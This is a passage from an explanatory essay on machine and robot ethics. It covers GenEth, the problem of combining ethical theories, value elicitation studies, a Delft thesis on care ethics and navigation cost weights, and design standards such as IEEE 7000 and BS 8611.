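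The Andersons reused this approach for an eldercare robot, which they demonstrated in 2010 on a NAO humanoid. The robot reminds a patient to take medicine and works out when to accept a refusal and when to alert a supervisor. It strikes that balance using the judged cases, whereas someone has to choose the settings for the later medicine robot with an adjustable character.

In *GenEth* (2014), the Andersons described a general tool for producing such principles. It compares two actions duty by duty and looks for the differences that explain ethicists' verdicts. Suppose that alerting a supervisor always reduces the patient's autonomy by 2 points. If the patient refuses a painkiller, alerting the supervisor prevents no harm, and the ethicists would accept the refusal. If the patient refuses insulin, alerting the supervisor prevents 2 points of harm, and they would do it. The program can infer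 that 2 points of harm outweigh 2 points of autonomy, but it needs another verdict to determine whether 1 point would. If ethicists gave opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, either a verdict would be wrong or the scores would omit a relevant difference.

The Andersons tested the resulting principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the one who agreed least often did so on only 20 of the 28 questions.

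That is a good result for so few cases, but it measures agreement with ethicists, who could all be wrong. The method also learns from cases on which ethicists agree, so it helps least with the most disputed ones. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* warns that a model trained on unrepresentative data will work better for the groups that appear in it most. Similarly, if none of the cases involves a blocked ramp, the program can't learn how much one matters.

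### Who decides when the theories conflict?

The main objection to all these methods is that combining theories requires a rule for resolving conflicts between them, and none of the three provides one. A utilitarian has no reason to accept a cap that lowers total well-being. A deontologist might welcome a cap, but the figure of one in 10,000 doesn't follow from any duty. A virtue ethicist would leave the matter to practical wisdom, which the robot doesn't have.

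Some designers rank the theories, using a second one only when the dominant one gives no answer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* points out that it is often unclear when to switch, and that the second theory may still recommend something that conflicts with the first.

Baum and Slavkovik agree with Seth Baum that designers who let the public supply the rule, as in Geisslinger's survey, would still have to make moral choices, and warn that these choices are often harder to see. They separate three tasks that people tend to confuse: combining different values, such as privacy and health; deciding under uncertainty about the facts or about morality; and combining different people's opinions.

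Combining values is a task of its own, because the same moral considerations can lead to different verdicts depending on how a program combines them. In a simplified example, a moderation program must decide whether to remove the wartime photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child, from a news post. Removing it has one consideration in its favour, the protection of children. Leaving it up has two, because the picture is in the public domain and historically important. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, the program must leave the picture up. If a single unfavourable consideration is enough to veto an option, neither option may be permissible.

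Opinion polls can't replace reasoning about moral uncertainty. Suppose a team is 70% confident in a utilitarian view under which blocking a ramp scores +10, and 30% confident in a rights-based view under which it scores −50. A detour scores 0 under both. The expected moral value of blocking the ramp is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, so the robot should take the detour. But if 70% of voters hold the utilitarian view and 30% the rights-based one, a majority vote would block the ramp. The share of people who hold a view is also not the probability that it is true. One problem with the calculation is that it assumes both views can be scored on the same scale.

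Geisslinger's survey involved several of these hidden choices. He based the questions on the assumption that a fair division of risk was some mixture of three principles, and he averaged answers that varied widely. He recruited respondents through LinkedIn and a journal article, and most were men in their twenties. Somebody had to judge this method and sample good enough for setting the weights.

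Baum and Slavkovik would let engineers keep asking people, but want the assumptions stated openly so that others can challenge them. They also think that some decisions shouldn't depend on a collective verdict, and that a representative of the people affected might sometimes hold a veto. For example, a representative of wheelchair users could veto any plan that blocks ramps.

Pluralists, who think that several values or duties matter and that none reduces to the others, would not see the lack of a rule for ranking them as a defect. Ross held that no formula can rank duties, and people still keep promises and help strangers. Choosing a single theory wouldn't remove the problem, since utilitarians may still have to weigh health against freedom, and deontologists' rules can conflict.

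This is a good defence of combining theories, but it helps a person more than a robot. A person can judge each conflict as it comes up, whereas an engineer usually has to put some rule into the software beforehand. The engineer can at least find out where the rule matters. In Geisslinger's simulations, the paths that different principles favoured were often close together, but in some scenarios they were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. A team can pick out those scenarios, decide what the car should do in each and write down why, so that a cyclist who bears the extra risk can dispute the reasoning.

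## What happens when engineers try to use the theories?

Geisslinger and the Andersons set out to build ethical machines, so they chose their principles before they started programming. Most engineers start with a product, a deadline and a lot of other people's software. Two studies looked at how people in roughly that position can use ethics. In one, IT students used the three theories to list the values a product might help or harm. In the other, a mechanical engineering student at a Dutch robotics company tried to turn care ethics into code that steers a robot along a corridor.

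### Three questions about a teddy bear

Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, asked 71 master's students in IT to examine a smart teddy bear, a courier app or a telemedicine platform. The students were doing value elicitation, the stage of design at which a team finds out which values a product will help or harm, and for whom. They answered one question from each theory. In substance, the questions were:

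- From utilitarianism: what good and bad consequences could the product have for everyone it affects?
- From virtue ethics: what could the product do to people's character if they used it for a long time?
- From deontology: which of your own principles does the product affect that matter enough for everyone to follow them?

Each question uses only part of its theory. For the utilitarian question, students had to identify consequences but not add them up. The virtue question covers the character of the people who live with the product, but not that of its designers. The deontological question uses Kant's idea of a universal law without his test, since the students only had to name principles they already held. A student who had never thought about recording other people's children might have no principle to report.

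This simplification is sensible for a team at the start of a project. Suppose the bear listens to a child and talks back. The utilitarian question might lead the team to consider comfort for the child, a break for the parents and the risk that recordings leak. The virtue question might lead them to consider patience, because a child who can switch a friend off gets less practice at waiting for one. The deontological question might lead someone to object to recording a visiting child whose parents never agreed to it. These answers are invented, but they show that a team can use all three questions without deciding which theory is true.

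The students produced 1,264 value ideas, or about 18 each.

| Question | Value ideas | Share of total | Average per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 583 | 46% | 8.2 |
| Virtue ethics | 386 | 31% | 5.4 |
| Deontological | 295 | 23% | 4.2 |

The counts don't show that utilitarianism is nearly twice as useful as deontology. All the students answered the questions in the same order, so the counts may partly reflect tiredness or a tendency to write down the most obvious ideas first. The researchers would have had to vary the order between students to separate its effect from that of the theory. The counts also don't measure importance, and eight convenient features of a courier app don't outweigh one good reason not to track couriers after work.

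The researchers distinguished instrumental values, intrinsic values and virtues. An instrumental value is good because of what it leads to. A fast connection, for example, lets a doctor see a patient in time. An intrinsic value, such as health, is good for its own sake. Engineers find instrumental values the easiest to build because they can directly measure things like connection speed. But a team that considers only instrumental values can meet every requirement without checking whether patients are any healthier.

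The students hardly mentioned the environment, although a courier app affects traffic and packaging, and a smart toy eventually becomes electronic waste. Utilitarianism is hard to blame for this, since pollution also harms people who don't use the app. It is more likely that the students thought of the people they could most easily picture using the product, since a question about "everyone affected" doesn't specify who those people are.

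The same weakness would matter more for a robot that moves around in public, because it can physically get in people's way, for example by blocking a kerb ramp. None of the three products was a mobile robot. The researchers also didn't involve the people whom the products would affect, such as the children, couriers and patients, so the exercise shows what IT students can think of with the help of three questions but not what they missed.

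### Do the questions improve on ordinary planning?

Companies often plan new products with a roadmap, a chart of which technologies and features to add and when. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared this method with the three ethical questions for the same kinds of product. The theories led participants to name more values, including higher ones such as freedom and personal growth. The values also covered society as well as the individual, and were more varied and more original. One example was human contact, which a team planning a telemedicine system could easily forget because the system is meant to let doctors treat patients remotely. Participants also identified possible social and ethical problems and suggested ways to reduce them.

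This is good evidence that asking about ethics adds something to a roadmap, but weaker evidence for the theories themselves, because a roadmap directs people's attention to technology. A plain question such as "who could this hurt, and how?" might have done nearly as well as the theories, and comparing them with that question would be a harder test. Bednar and Spiekermann propose combining the two approaches, which they call value-based roadmapping.

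The most worrying result comes from Bednar's doctoral dissertation, in which participants remained optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored critical arguments they had written down themselves. Bednar calls this a bias in favour of technological innovation.

A utilitarian could sometimes defend the students, since a product can do more good than harm despite serious drawbacks, but the students would first have to weigh those drawbacks against the benefits. A deontologist would find it harder to defend them, because someone who has just written that everyone should respect a child's privacy, and that the bear violates it, has a reason to change the bear or not build it. Students can answer all three questions about what is at stake without deciding whether an objection is strong enough to stop the project. A team needs another way to ensure that objections lead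 to a decision, especially when the people who wrote them want the product built.

### Care ethics at a Dutch robotics company

*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an attempt to turn a list of values into software. Landuyt did much of the work as an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch company of 10 to 20 professionals that began in nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines and has been moving into healthcare.

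Landuyt started from care ethics instead of the three main theories. Care ethicists think that morality begins with people's needs and with the relationships in which others meet them. The political theorist Joan Tronto describes care as a practice, not a feeling, and her account has four elements:

- Attentiveness: noticing that someone has a need.
- Responsibility: taking it on oneself to do something about it.
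- Competence: meeting the need well.
- Responsiveness: observing how the person reacts, to check that the care has worked.

Care ethics has most in common with virtue ethics, which also values attention and good judgement. But a virtue ethicist looks at the carer's character, while a care ethicist looks at what happens between two people. To a care ethicist, a kind nurse who never finds out whether the patient is still in pain hasn't finished caring for them. Care ethics differs more from utilitarianism, because a care ethicist doesn't treat a patient's need as an amount to be added to everyone else's.

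The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics to fill a gap in value sensitive design, which gives a team a method for finding values but leaves open which ones matter. In her care-centred version, an activity counts as care only if it responds to a need rather than a want and involves some reciprocity between the caregiver and the person receiving care. A team first studies how care works without the robot and what each person is responsible for. It then describes the robot, examines how it would change care, compares the two situations and makes recommendations.

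The method goes straight from describing the robot to evaluating it. When Landuyt showed it to the company's engineers, one of them said it offered little guidance for day-to-day development. The engineers rarely build a robot from scratch and spend much of their time adapting existing software to a new place. Landuyt therefore added a development phase and turned the method into a repeating cycle, so that problems found in one version would shape the next.

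He tried it on the Tiago, a wheeled robot with a lifting torso, which would carry supplies and waste between wards. He studied only how the robot moves along corridors and passes people without touching them. Care ethics is relevant even to a robot that only carries things, because a resident who has to press herself against the wall to let it by will not feel well looked after.

### When the same word means two things

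Landuyt drew on interviews with 19 people, including carers, managers and robotics engineers. The engineers and care staff used many of the same words to describe what they wanted from a robot, but they meant different things by them.

| Word | What care staff meant | What engineers meant |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body and mood | A sensor detects a person or an obstacle |
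| Responsiveness | The patient feels heard | The machine confirms a command with a light or a click |
| Competence | People trust the robot and go along with it | The robot completes its task |
| Responsibility | Taking work off the staff | Knowing who is liable if something goes wrong |
| Justice | Not shutting out older people who find technology hard | One general solution for everyone |

The engineers' meanings are reasonable, since a sensor that raises an alarm when a patient gets out of bed may prevent a fall, and somebody has to be liable for an accident. Each group described the part of the job it would have to answer for. But a meeting could end with everyone agreeing that the robot must be attentive, and the engineers could then deliver a robot that detects obstacles, convinced they had done what the nurses asked. Landuyt acknowledges that the table reflects how people talked about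 one project. He also interviewed only four engineers at the company, so the table doesn't show how the two professions think in general.

Care ethics can't settle such a disagreement by itself. Tronto's account supports the nurses, because noticing a need takes more than detecting a body. But it doesn't specify which needs a robot with a laser scanner 20 centimetres above the floor should be able to notice.

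To connect the two vocabularies, Landuyt used a value hierarchy, a diagram developed by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. It breaks each value down into norms, and each norm into design requirements. Responsiveness, for example, became the norm that people should be able to tell from the robot's movement where it is going. The Tiago can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives no warning. Landuyt therefore programmed it to turn before changing direction, accepting that it would be slower in order to make it more predictable.

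An engineer can test that requirement by checking whether the robot ever slides, but it captures little of what the care staff meant. A robot can signal its turns perfectly and still leave a frightened resident feeling ignored. Even more is lost with attentiveness, which became a requirement that the robot give people more weight the closer they are. The robot would then treat a confused resident and a visitor reading a poster alike if both stood a metre away. Like Winfield's software, which scored a person's safety by distance, the requirement replaces something important with something a robot can measure. The hierarchy at least shows the original value alongside the requirement, so a nurse can see what the requirement leaves out.

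Landuyt concludes that the engineers had the moral will but lacked the moral skill to act on it. One engineer explained that a robot's lifting capacity is much easier to measure than a patient's experience of it. "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account," he said of the experience. The project leader admitted that the team left this kind of evaluation until the last chance because they had no structure for doing it earlier.

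The explanation fits what the engineers said, but few engineers would tell an interviewer that they don't care about patients. The company had also volunteered to have its working methods examined, so its staff may have been unusually receptive. An engineer at another firm might know how to consult residents but have no budget for it, a problem some practitioners described in interviews about public robots.

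Landuyt reports that the engineers stayed mostly silent when he presented ethical requirements as text, but began to argue about them when he drew the method as a cycle. He also says the value hierarchy gave them a vocabulary for defending slower, more considerate behaviour against commercial pressure. Both observations come from his own time on the team, and he warns that another researcher might struggle to repeat them.

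### How a weight becomes an ethical choice

The most instructive part of the thesis concerns a few numbers in the robot's software. Many robots use an open-source navigation package called Nav2. When a person blocks the way, Nav2 may make the robot stop or turn on the spot until it finds a way through. Landuyt compared it with a planner called social momentum, which other researchers had designed to make a robot commit early to passing on one side. This is meant to keep the robot and the person from repeatedly moving to the same side, as two strangers sometimes do in a corridor.

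Every 0.05 seconds, the social momentum planner generates 250 possible paths and predicts where each would take the robot over the next three seconds. It scores each path with a cost function and picks from the results a movement with a low cost:

J = w_goal C_goal + w_safe C_obs + w_social C_momentum

C_goal measures how poorly the robot is progressing towards its destination, C_obs measures the danger of hitting something, and C_momentum measures how unclear or changeable the robot's choice of side is. Each *w* is the weight on the corresponding cost.

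Suppose a resident is walking towards the robot, and the planner has narrowed its options to three. With w_goal at 2 and w_safe at 5, the choice depends on w_social. (The costs are invented.)

| Path | C_goal | C_obs | C_momentum | J if w_social = 1 | J if w_social = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, swerving late | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Curve to one side early | 4 | 2 | 1 | 19 | 21 |
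| Stop and wait | 8 | 1 | 2 | 23 | 27 |

With a social weight of 1, the robot drives straight at the resident and swerves late. With a weight of 3, it moves aside early. The robot's behaviour changes at 2, where the two paths tie at 20. The corridor, the resident and the sensors are the same in each case. Whoever chose the weight decided whether the resident or the delivery would have to wait, perhaps without realising that this was an ethical decision.

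To find which side the robot has chosen, the planner calculates the angular momentum of the robot and the person about the midpoint between them. With that midpoint as the origin, each contributes x·v_y − y·v_x, where (x, y) is its position and (v_x, v_y) is its velocity. For example, the robot might be at (−2, 0.3) metres, moving forward at 0.4 metres per second, while the person is at (2, −0.3), walking towards it at 1 metre per second.

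- Robot: (−2 × 0) − (0.3 × 0.4) = −0.12
- Person: (2 × 0) − (−0.3 × −1) = −0.30

The total, L, is −0.42. If the robot crossed over to pass on the other side, L would be +0.42. The planner can therefore detect a switch of sides by checking whether L changes sign.

Landuyt found how the code he had inherited turned this into a cost. If the sign stays the same from one step to the next, the path gets a reward of 11 times the size of L, which here lowers its cost by 4.62. If the sign flips, the path gets a fixed penalty of 10. Progress towards the goal has a weight of 2. The programmers had written all these numbers directly into the code, so if a nurse had found the robot too hesitant or too pushy, somebody would have had to edit the program to change its behaviour.

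According to Landuyt, the code in effect makes the robot value politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency, because 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5. He is right that the numbers contain an ethical choice, but the ratio is misleading because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the cost it multiplies. If C_goal were a distance, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres would make it 100 times larger, and the robot would become far less polite even with the same weights.

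Another line of the same code multiplies the penalty for nearing fixed obstacles, such as walls, by 5, and the penalty for nearing moving ones, such as people, by 1. The two penalties may use different scales, so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the robot gives avoiding walls a higher priority than avoiding people. To find out, an engineer has to run the robot, change one number at a time and see at what point its behavior changes.

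The "politeness" reward grows with the size of L, which increases when the robot leaves people a wider gap, as the name suggests, but also when it moves past them faster. A cap of 0.4 metres per second limits the robot's speed. The cap is a hard constraint, because no amount of reward allows a path to exceed it.

The theories help an engineer think about what kind of number each of these should be. A utilitarian would want the weights to reflect how much a late delivery matters to the ward compared with an unpleasant encounter in the corridor. A deontologist would probably replace some of the weights with limits, such as a minimum distance from anyone who uses a walking frame. A virtue ethicist or care ethicist would ask how a considerate porter would move. The number 11 can't be derived from any of these theories, and there is no sign that whoever entered it tried to do so.

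The default settings of other tools can also determine such choices. In the simulator that Landuyt used, human figures appeared on the screen, but the robot's laser scanner passed through them. He had to write a program that sent their positions to the planner before he could test any social behaviour. He sees this as a bias built into engineering tools. It may just have been an unfinished feature, but either way, an engineer in a hurry could have tuned the robot in a corridor where it detected no people.

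Landuyt suggests giving care staff a slider to adjust the weights between urgency and comfort while the robot is running. This would show that a choice is being made and let people who know the corridor make it. But it would leave open whose comfort counts. An overworked night nurse has good reason to push the slider towards urgency, and the residents couldn't change the setting themselves.

### Did hospitals and care homes want different robots?

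Landuyt tested both planners in three scenes in a simulated corridor: a busy hallway, a narrow pass and an emergency in which a nurse rushes towards the robot. He measured smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers in a car feel as a lurch. He set the limit for comfortable movement at 5 metres per second cubed. In the hallway and the narrow pass, Nav2 had a typical jerk of about 12 to 14, compared with 3 to 4 for social momentum.

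Social momentum moved smoothly but took longer routes than Nav2. In the narrow pass, its typical path was about 1.5 times the straight-line distance, compared with 1.2 for Nav2. To reach a point 20 metres away, that would mean driving about 30 metres instead of 24.

It also often came within 45 centimetres of people, which researchers on personal space call the intimate zone. In the busy hallway, Nav2 generally stayed further away. A team that measured only jerk would have missed that the planner designed to be considerate, though smoother and easier to read, got closer to people than the one designed for efficiency.

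Twenty people then watched videos of the two planners and chose between them for each scene. They included seven care workers, four support staff, three managers, three robotics engineers and a doctor. Landuyt reports that hospital evaluators strongly preferred Nav2 in the hallway and the narrow pass because it kept to its line and they could predict it. He says care-home evaluators preferred social momentum because it curved early, which they saw as attentive, while they saw Nav2's stopping as a failure to respond. He concludes that using a single navigation style in every building is a mistake.

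His own data give that conclusion little support. An appendix lists the choices of 16 of the 20 evaluators, and the table below shows how many of them chose social momentum.

| Where the evaluators came from | Busy hallway | Narrow pass | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care homes (7 people) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hospitals (6 people) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Clinics and disability care (3 people) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

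In both everyday scenes, most of the listed care-home evaluators chose Nav2, as did most of the hospital evaluators. The four missing people might change the care-home result for the hallway, but not for the narrow pass, where Nav2 would still win by six votes to five even if all four came from care homes and chose social momentum. In the hallway, three of the seven care-home evaluators chose social momentum, compared with one of the six hospital evaluators, but that difference would have disappeared if one person in each group had chosen differently.

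The scene made a much clearer difference than the institution. Of the 16 people listed, 14 preferred Nav2 in the narrow pass, and 14 preferred social momentum in the emergency. Twelve switched between the two. Evaluators from both hospitals and care homes seem to have wanted a robot that keeps to its path on an ordinary day and gets out of the way when a nurse is running. If so, a robot may need to change its behaviour within a single corridor, which is harder than giving each building its own settings because the robot has to recognise an emergency.

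Care homes and hospitals may plausibly still need different robots. One roboticist told Landuyt that quietness matters in a hospital, where patients need rest, but often doesn't in a care home, because many residents are hard of hearing. That is a reasonable guess about an average resident, but a team that relies on it could end up with a loud robot outside the room of someone who hears well.

Landuyt turned his conclusion into separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes, and their errors show how easily an ethical judgement can be misstated in a specification. In one table, he tells engineers to let the robot pass close to people in hospitals and to leave a wide margin in care homes. A list a page or so later recommends the reverse. The table also sets an average speed of more than 0.8 metres per second for hospital robots, twice the top speed that the code allows.

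The comparison between the planners has other weaknesses, several of which Landuyt points out himself. Nav2 uses a map of the whole building, while his version of social momentum reacted only to its immediate surroundings and had trouble with walls. Evaluators who disliked it may have been objecting to its clumsy driving rather than its politeness. The simulated people followed fixed routes and didn't react to the robot even when they were about to walk into it, so the comparison couldn't show whether the early curve would have helped a real person decide which way to go.

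Landuyt also draws a conclusion that the emergency scene doesn't fully support. In interviews, people had spoken a great deal about justice and patients' autonomy, yet in the emergency they chose the planner that kept traffic moving. He takes this as proof that interviews record an idealised picture of care and that a working prototype shows what people really want. But letting a nurse reach a patient quickly doesn't obviously conflict with anyone's autonomy, and the evaluators were still answering an interviewer's questions, this time about a video.

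The evaluation didn't meet a standard from care ethics. In Tronto's account, care is complete only when the carer has seen how the person receiving it responds, but nearly everyone who judged the robot was a professional. Only one of the 16 people listed was a patient. That patient, who lived in or attended a care home, chose Nav2 in the busy hallway and social momentum in the narrow pass. None of the other six care-home evaluators chose that combination.

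## What steps can a robot design team follow?

Landuyt had already programmed his care robot when the only patient listed among its judges saw it. Engineers can involve the people affected much earlier by using value sensitive design, the international standard IEEE 7000 or the British standard BS 8611. Each of these methods helps a team find out what is at stake before changes become expensive, but the team still has to make the decisions itself.

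### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman, an American researcher in human–computer interaction, and her colleagues began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s. It has three phases, which a team repeats as the design changes:

- **Conceptual.** The team identifies direct and indirect stakeholders and works out which of their values the robot could help or harm.
- **Empirical.** The team studies how people behave around the robot and what they think of it, using interviews, surveys and experiments.
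- **Technical.** Engineers look for features that support those values, and for existing features that undermine them.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who devised the care-centred version of the method, also helped apply it to a Danish medical drone. A courier was carrying about 32 blood samples a day by car and ferry from the island of Ærø to a larger hospital, so results could take several hours. The stakeholders included patients, health workers, couriers, ferry operators and taxpayers.

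The prototype has fixed wings, which need less power than rotors, so it can be light enough not to kill anyone it hits. It can carry only a small load, which suits urgent samples but not routine ones. It is painted like a Danish ambulance to show people what it is for, and a human pilot flies it, which makes it clearer who is responsible. The Zurich drone did a different job, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the Danish case shows that a team can design a machine's basic shape around the safety of the people below if it considers them early enough. A company that already has a drone as heavy as the Zurich one has to rely on a parachute.

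Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, write that value sensitive design has more than 200 case studies but lacks a strict process for companies to follow. Both belonged to the group that wrote IEEE 7000, so they are not neutral. Their criticism is still fair, because a team could complete all three phases of value sensitive design without recording which concern led to which feature.

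### IEEE 7000

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, approved the IEEE 7000 standard in June 2021 after five years' work. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), 154 experts took part at some point. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Companies can choose whether to use it.

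A team that follows the standard describes the system and the place where it will operate, finds and ranks the values at stake, turns them into requirements, and looks for anything that could stop the system from meeting them. The team keeps a record throughout. A "Value Lead", who needs to understand both ethics and engineering, guides the work.

The team finds the values by answering the three questions that Bednar and Spiekermann gave their students. The standard's versions of the utilitarian and virtue questions are about a system "used at scale". Scale matters for robots on a pavement because people may find one robot charming but fifty unbearable. Stakeholder representatives also answer the questions, and the team can add a fourth from a local philosophical or spiritual tradition.

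Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. In one exercise, students analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, who hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, found that helpfulness mattered most. Since only the second group visited the shop, the visit may explain the difference better than the list does. Either way, a team should visit the place where its robot will operate, such as a pavement.

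The most useful part of the standard is its path from a value to a technical feature. For a blocked ramp, it might look like this:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Core value | Freedom of movement |
| Value quality (what the value means in this setting) | Getting off the road without delay |
| Ethical value requirement | No one ever has to wait for a robot to leave a ramp |
| Threat to the requirement | The robot's map shows the ramp two metres from its real position |
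| Control | The robot also looks for ramps with its camera |

The team numbers each link and enters it in a Value Register, so an inspector can trace a feature back to the concern behind it. Some requirements need staff instead of software. In the fashion shop, a help button would be useless without enough assistants to answer it, and a delivery company needs people to collect broken robots.

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and whether the organisation treats people merely as a means. The latter is Kant's formula of humanity, now part of an engineering standard. It can rule out some plans, but it doesn't determine how much of one value to give up for another.

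### BS 8611

BS 8611 is a British Standards Institution (BSI) guide to the ethical hazards of robots, which include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones (BSI, 2023). For example, a team could list a robot parked on a ramp as a social hazard even if it never touches anyone. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), replaces the 2016 edition, which BSI has withdrawn.

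Engineers who assess physical risks will find this approach familiar, because they already identify hazards and then try to remove or reduce them. Its weakness is that a team can reduce every hazard on its list without asking whether anyone needs the robot.

### Before the company fixes the robot's purpose

Suppose a company wants robots to deliver groceries in an imaginary town of 100,000 people. Its design team could take the seven steps below. Steps marked "Inference" rest on cases such as Chicago's or on the arguments about aggregation, and no standard or study prescribes them.

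| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask whether to build the robot | Study (Axelsson's workshops); inference for deciding in advance what would end the project |
| 2. Bring in indirect stakeholders before fixing the purpose | Standard (IEEE 7000) and a case study |
| 3. Ask the three ethical questions | Standard (IEEE 7000) |
| 4. Set prohibitions and a limit on each person's risk | Inference, partly from radiation protection |
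| 5. Record every weight with its reason and author | Standard (IEEE 7000) for keeping a register; inference for including weights |
| 6. Test with the people most exposed | Study (interviews and workshops with disabled people) |
| 7. Let people complain, and be ready to stop | Untested proposal for complaints; inference for stopping |

A team hired to build a robot will seldom conclude that the town doesn't need one. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) hold designers accountable for the question of why anyone should create a prototype at all. The team should compare the robot with cargo bikes and collection lockers as well as cars. It should also write down in advance what would end the project, because the participants in Bednar's research largely ignored objections they had written themselves. For example, the company might cancel the project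 if fewer than half of the deliveries would replace a car journey.

The people who could be affected include wheelchair users, blind pedestrians, parents with pushchairs and couriers. The team needs to talk to them while it can still change the purpose. Spiekermann and Winkler report that, in a case study of a telemedicine company, managers who had already fixed the purpose were less willing to change it. A company that has ordered fifty robots may listen to complaints about their headlights, but not to a suggestion that it use bicycles instead.

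An open invitation would probably attract the wrong people. Menon, Carta and colleagues point out in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots* that early adopters of technology are more likely to volunteer for trials and consultations. These early adopters make up about 11% of British consumers and tend to be young, male, well educated and wealthy. In one survey about social robots, only 5% of respondents were over 55. The company should therefore approach disability groups directly, pay people for their time and let them take part from home.

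Menon and colleagues have devised a workshop in which teams of four to ten people look for situations where two good principles conflict. One of their techniques applies five prompts, adapted from industrial safety analysis, to each principle. For the principle "give way to pedestrians", the prompts might produce these problems:

- **Too much:** on a busy street, the robot gives way to everyone and never gets across the pavement.
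- **Not enough:** it gives way to people in front but not to those coming from the side.
- **Uniformly:** it leaves a wheelchair no more room than a jogger.
- **Inconsistently:** it moves left one day and right the next, so nobody can predict it.
- **Unequally:** its camera detects standing adults but misses small children.

The teams then swap situations and discuss what the robot should do in each. In an initial pilot, Menon and colleagues found only "an indicative trend" that the method engages people and improves their understanding. But the prompts are free to try and produce cases that engineers can test.

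The same people should help answer the three questions. They might answer the utilitarian question by listing saved time, blocked ramps and lost courier work. Someone might respond to the virtue question by asking whether children who enjoy tipping robots over will become less considerate, or whether residents will stop helping neighbours with their shopping. A team member might answer the deontological question by saying that nobody should have to wait in traffic for a machine to move.

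The team can then use a published list to check for gaps. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 publications and consulted ethics experts to produce a list of 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Their free web tool, the HRI Value Compass, gives questions for each topic. One topic the team might have missed is whether the robot invades bystanders' privacy.

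The list is designed for social robots in healthcare, education and homes, and the review behind it excluded service robots. Most of the topics concern the robot's user. Under agency, for example, a robot should not physically constrain "the user", but the person stuck below a blocked ramp isn't using the robot. A team designing a pavement robot should read "user" as "anyone the robot meets".

### Limits, weights and tests

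The team can now decide which rules the robot must follow, however much breaking them would satisfy customers. For example, it might forbid the robot to stop within 1.5 metres of a ramp. If the robot breaks down there, a fallback rule could require it to call an operator and release its brakes so that a passer-by can push it aside.

It also needs a limit on the risk to each person, such as one injury in 10,000 years of exposure. The town would have to divide that limit among the companies that operate there, so three companies would get one in 30,000 each.

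Weights handle the choices that remain. Suppose a robot can take a direct route along a narrow pavement or a longer one along a wide pavement. The narrow route takes 200 seconds and makes 12 people step aside, while the wide one takes 290 seconds and makes 2 people step aside. If the software treats each person who steps aside as equivalent to *w* seconds of delay, the costs are:

- Narrow route: 200 + 12*w*
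- Wide route: 290 + 2*w*

The two routes have equal costs when *w* is 9. With a weight of 5, the robot takes the narrow route (260 against 300), and with a weight of 15 it takes the wide one (320 against 380). The register should therefore record the weight of 15, who chose it, why, and that the robot's choice here changes at 9. A resident who thinks 15 is too low can then see that raising it to 20 wouldn't change this route, and an engineer who wants faster deliveries can't quietly reduce it to 8.

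Testing has to include people, because a robot that detects a cardboard wheelchair perfectly may still frighten the person in a real one. Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend that an independent organisation check a prototype using seven procedures, including practical tests and reviews of the software and the risk assessment. All seven examine the robot or its documents, and none specifically involves passers-by. The team should add trials with wheelchair users, scooter riders and blind pedestrians, and include them in choosing what to test.

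The team should test the robot on at least 300 passes, on different ramps and in different weather. A robot that wrongly stops on 1% of passes has a 37% chance of completing 100 passes without a mistake (0.99^100), but only about a 5% chance of completing 300.

The team should also test whether the robot can detect when it is lost. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two positioning systems. One is right 99% of the time but never detects its own errors, so it makes undetected errors 1% of the time. The other is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors, which leaves undetected errors just 0.1% of the time. They prefer the second system for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars. A robot using it on a pavement, though, would detect that it was lost almost 10% of the time, and if it stopped each time, it would often be in people's way. It would need somewhere safe to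 wait and a quick way to get help.

### Complaints and the power to stop

Some people will disagree with the robot's choices even after careful testing. For a robot controlled by a language model, Ng (2026) suggests in *Designing for Disagreement* that the organisation running the robot approve a short menu of priority rules, from which authorised staff choose one for a particular time and place. Ng doesn't let the model decide whom to help first because it may respond differently when people phrase the same request differently.

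In Ng's example, a guide robot in a busy station follows the rule "urgent needs first". A tourist asks for directions just before a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person first, tells the tourist which rule it is following and promises to return. The tourist can object by speaking or pressing a button, and may then get an explanation or help from a member of staff. The robot logs the objection for later review but doesn't change the rule for everyone.

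This is a sensible way to handle a dispute over who goes first, but nobody has tested it yet, and Ng acknowledges that some people may find it harder than others to complain. It is also too weak for someone who finds a robot on the same ramp every morning, because she needs the company to change the rule rather than explain it. The tourist also had no say in which rules were available to choose from.

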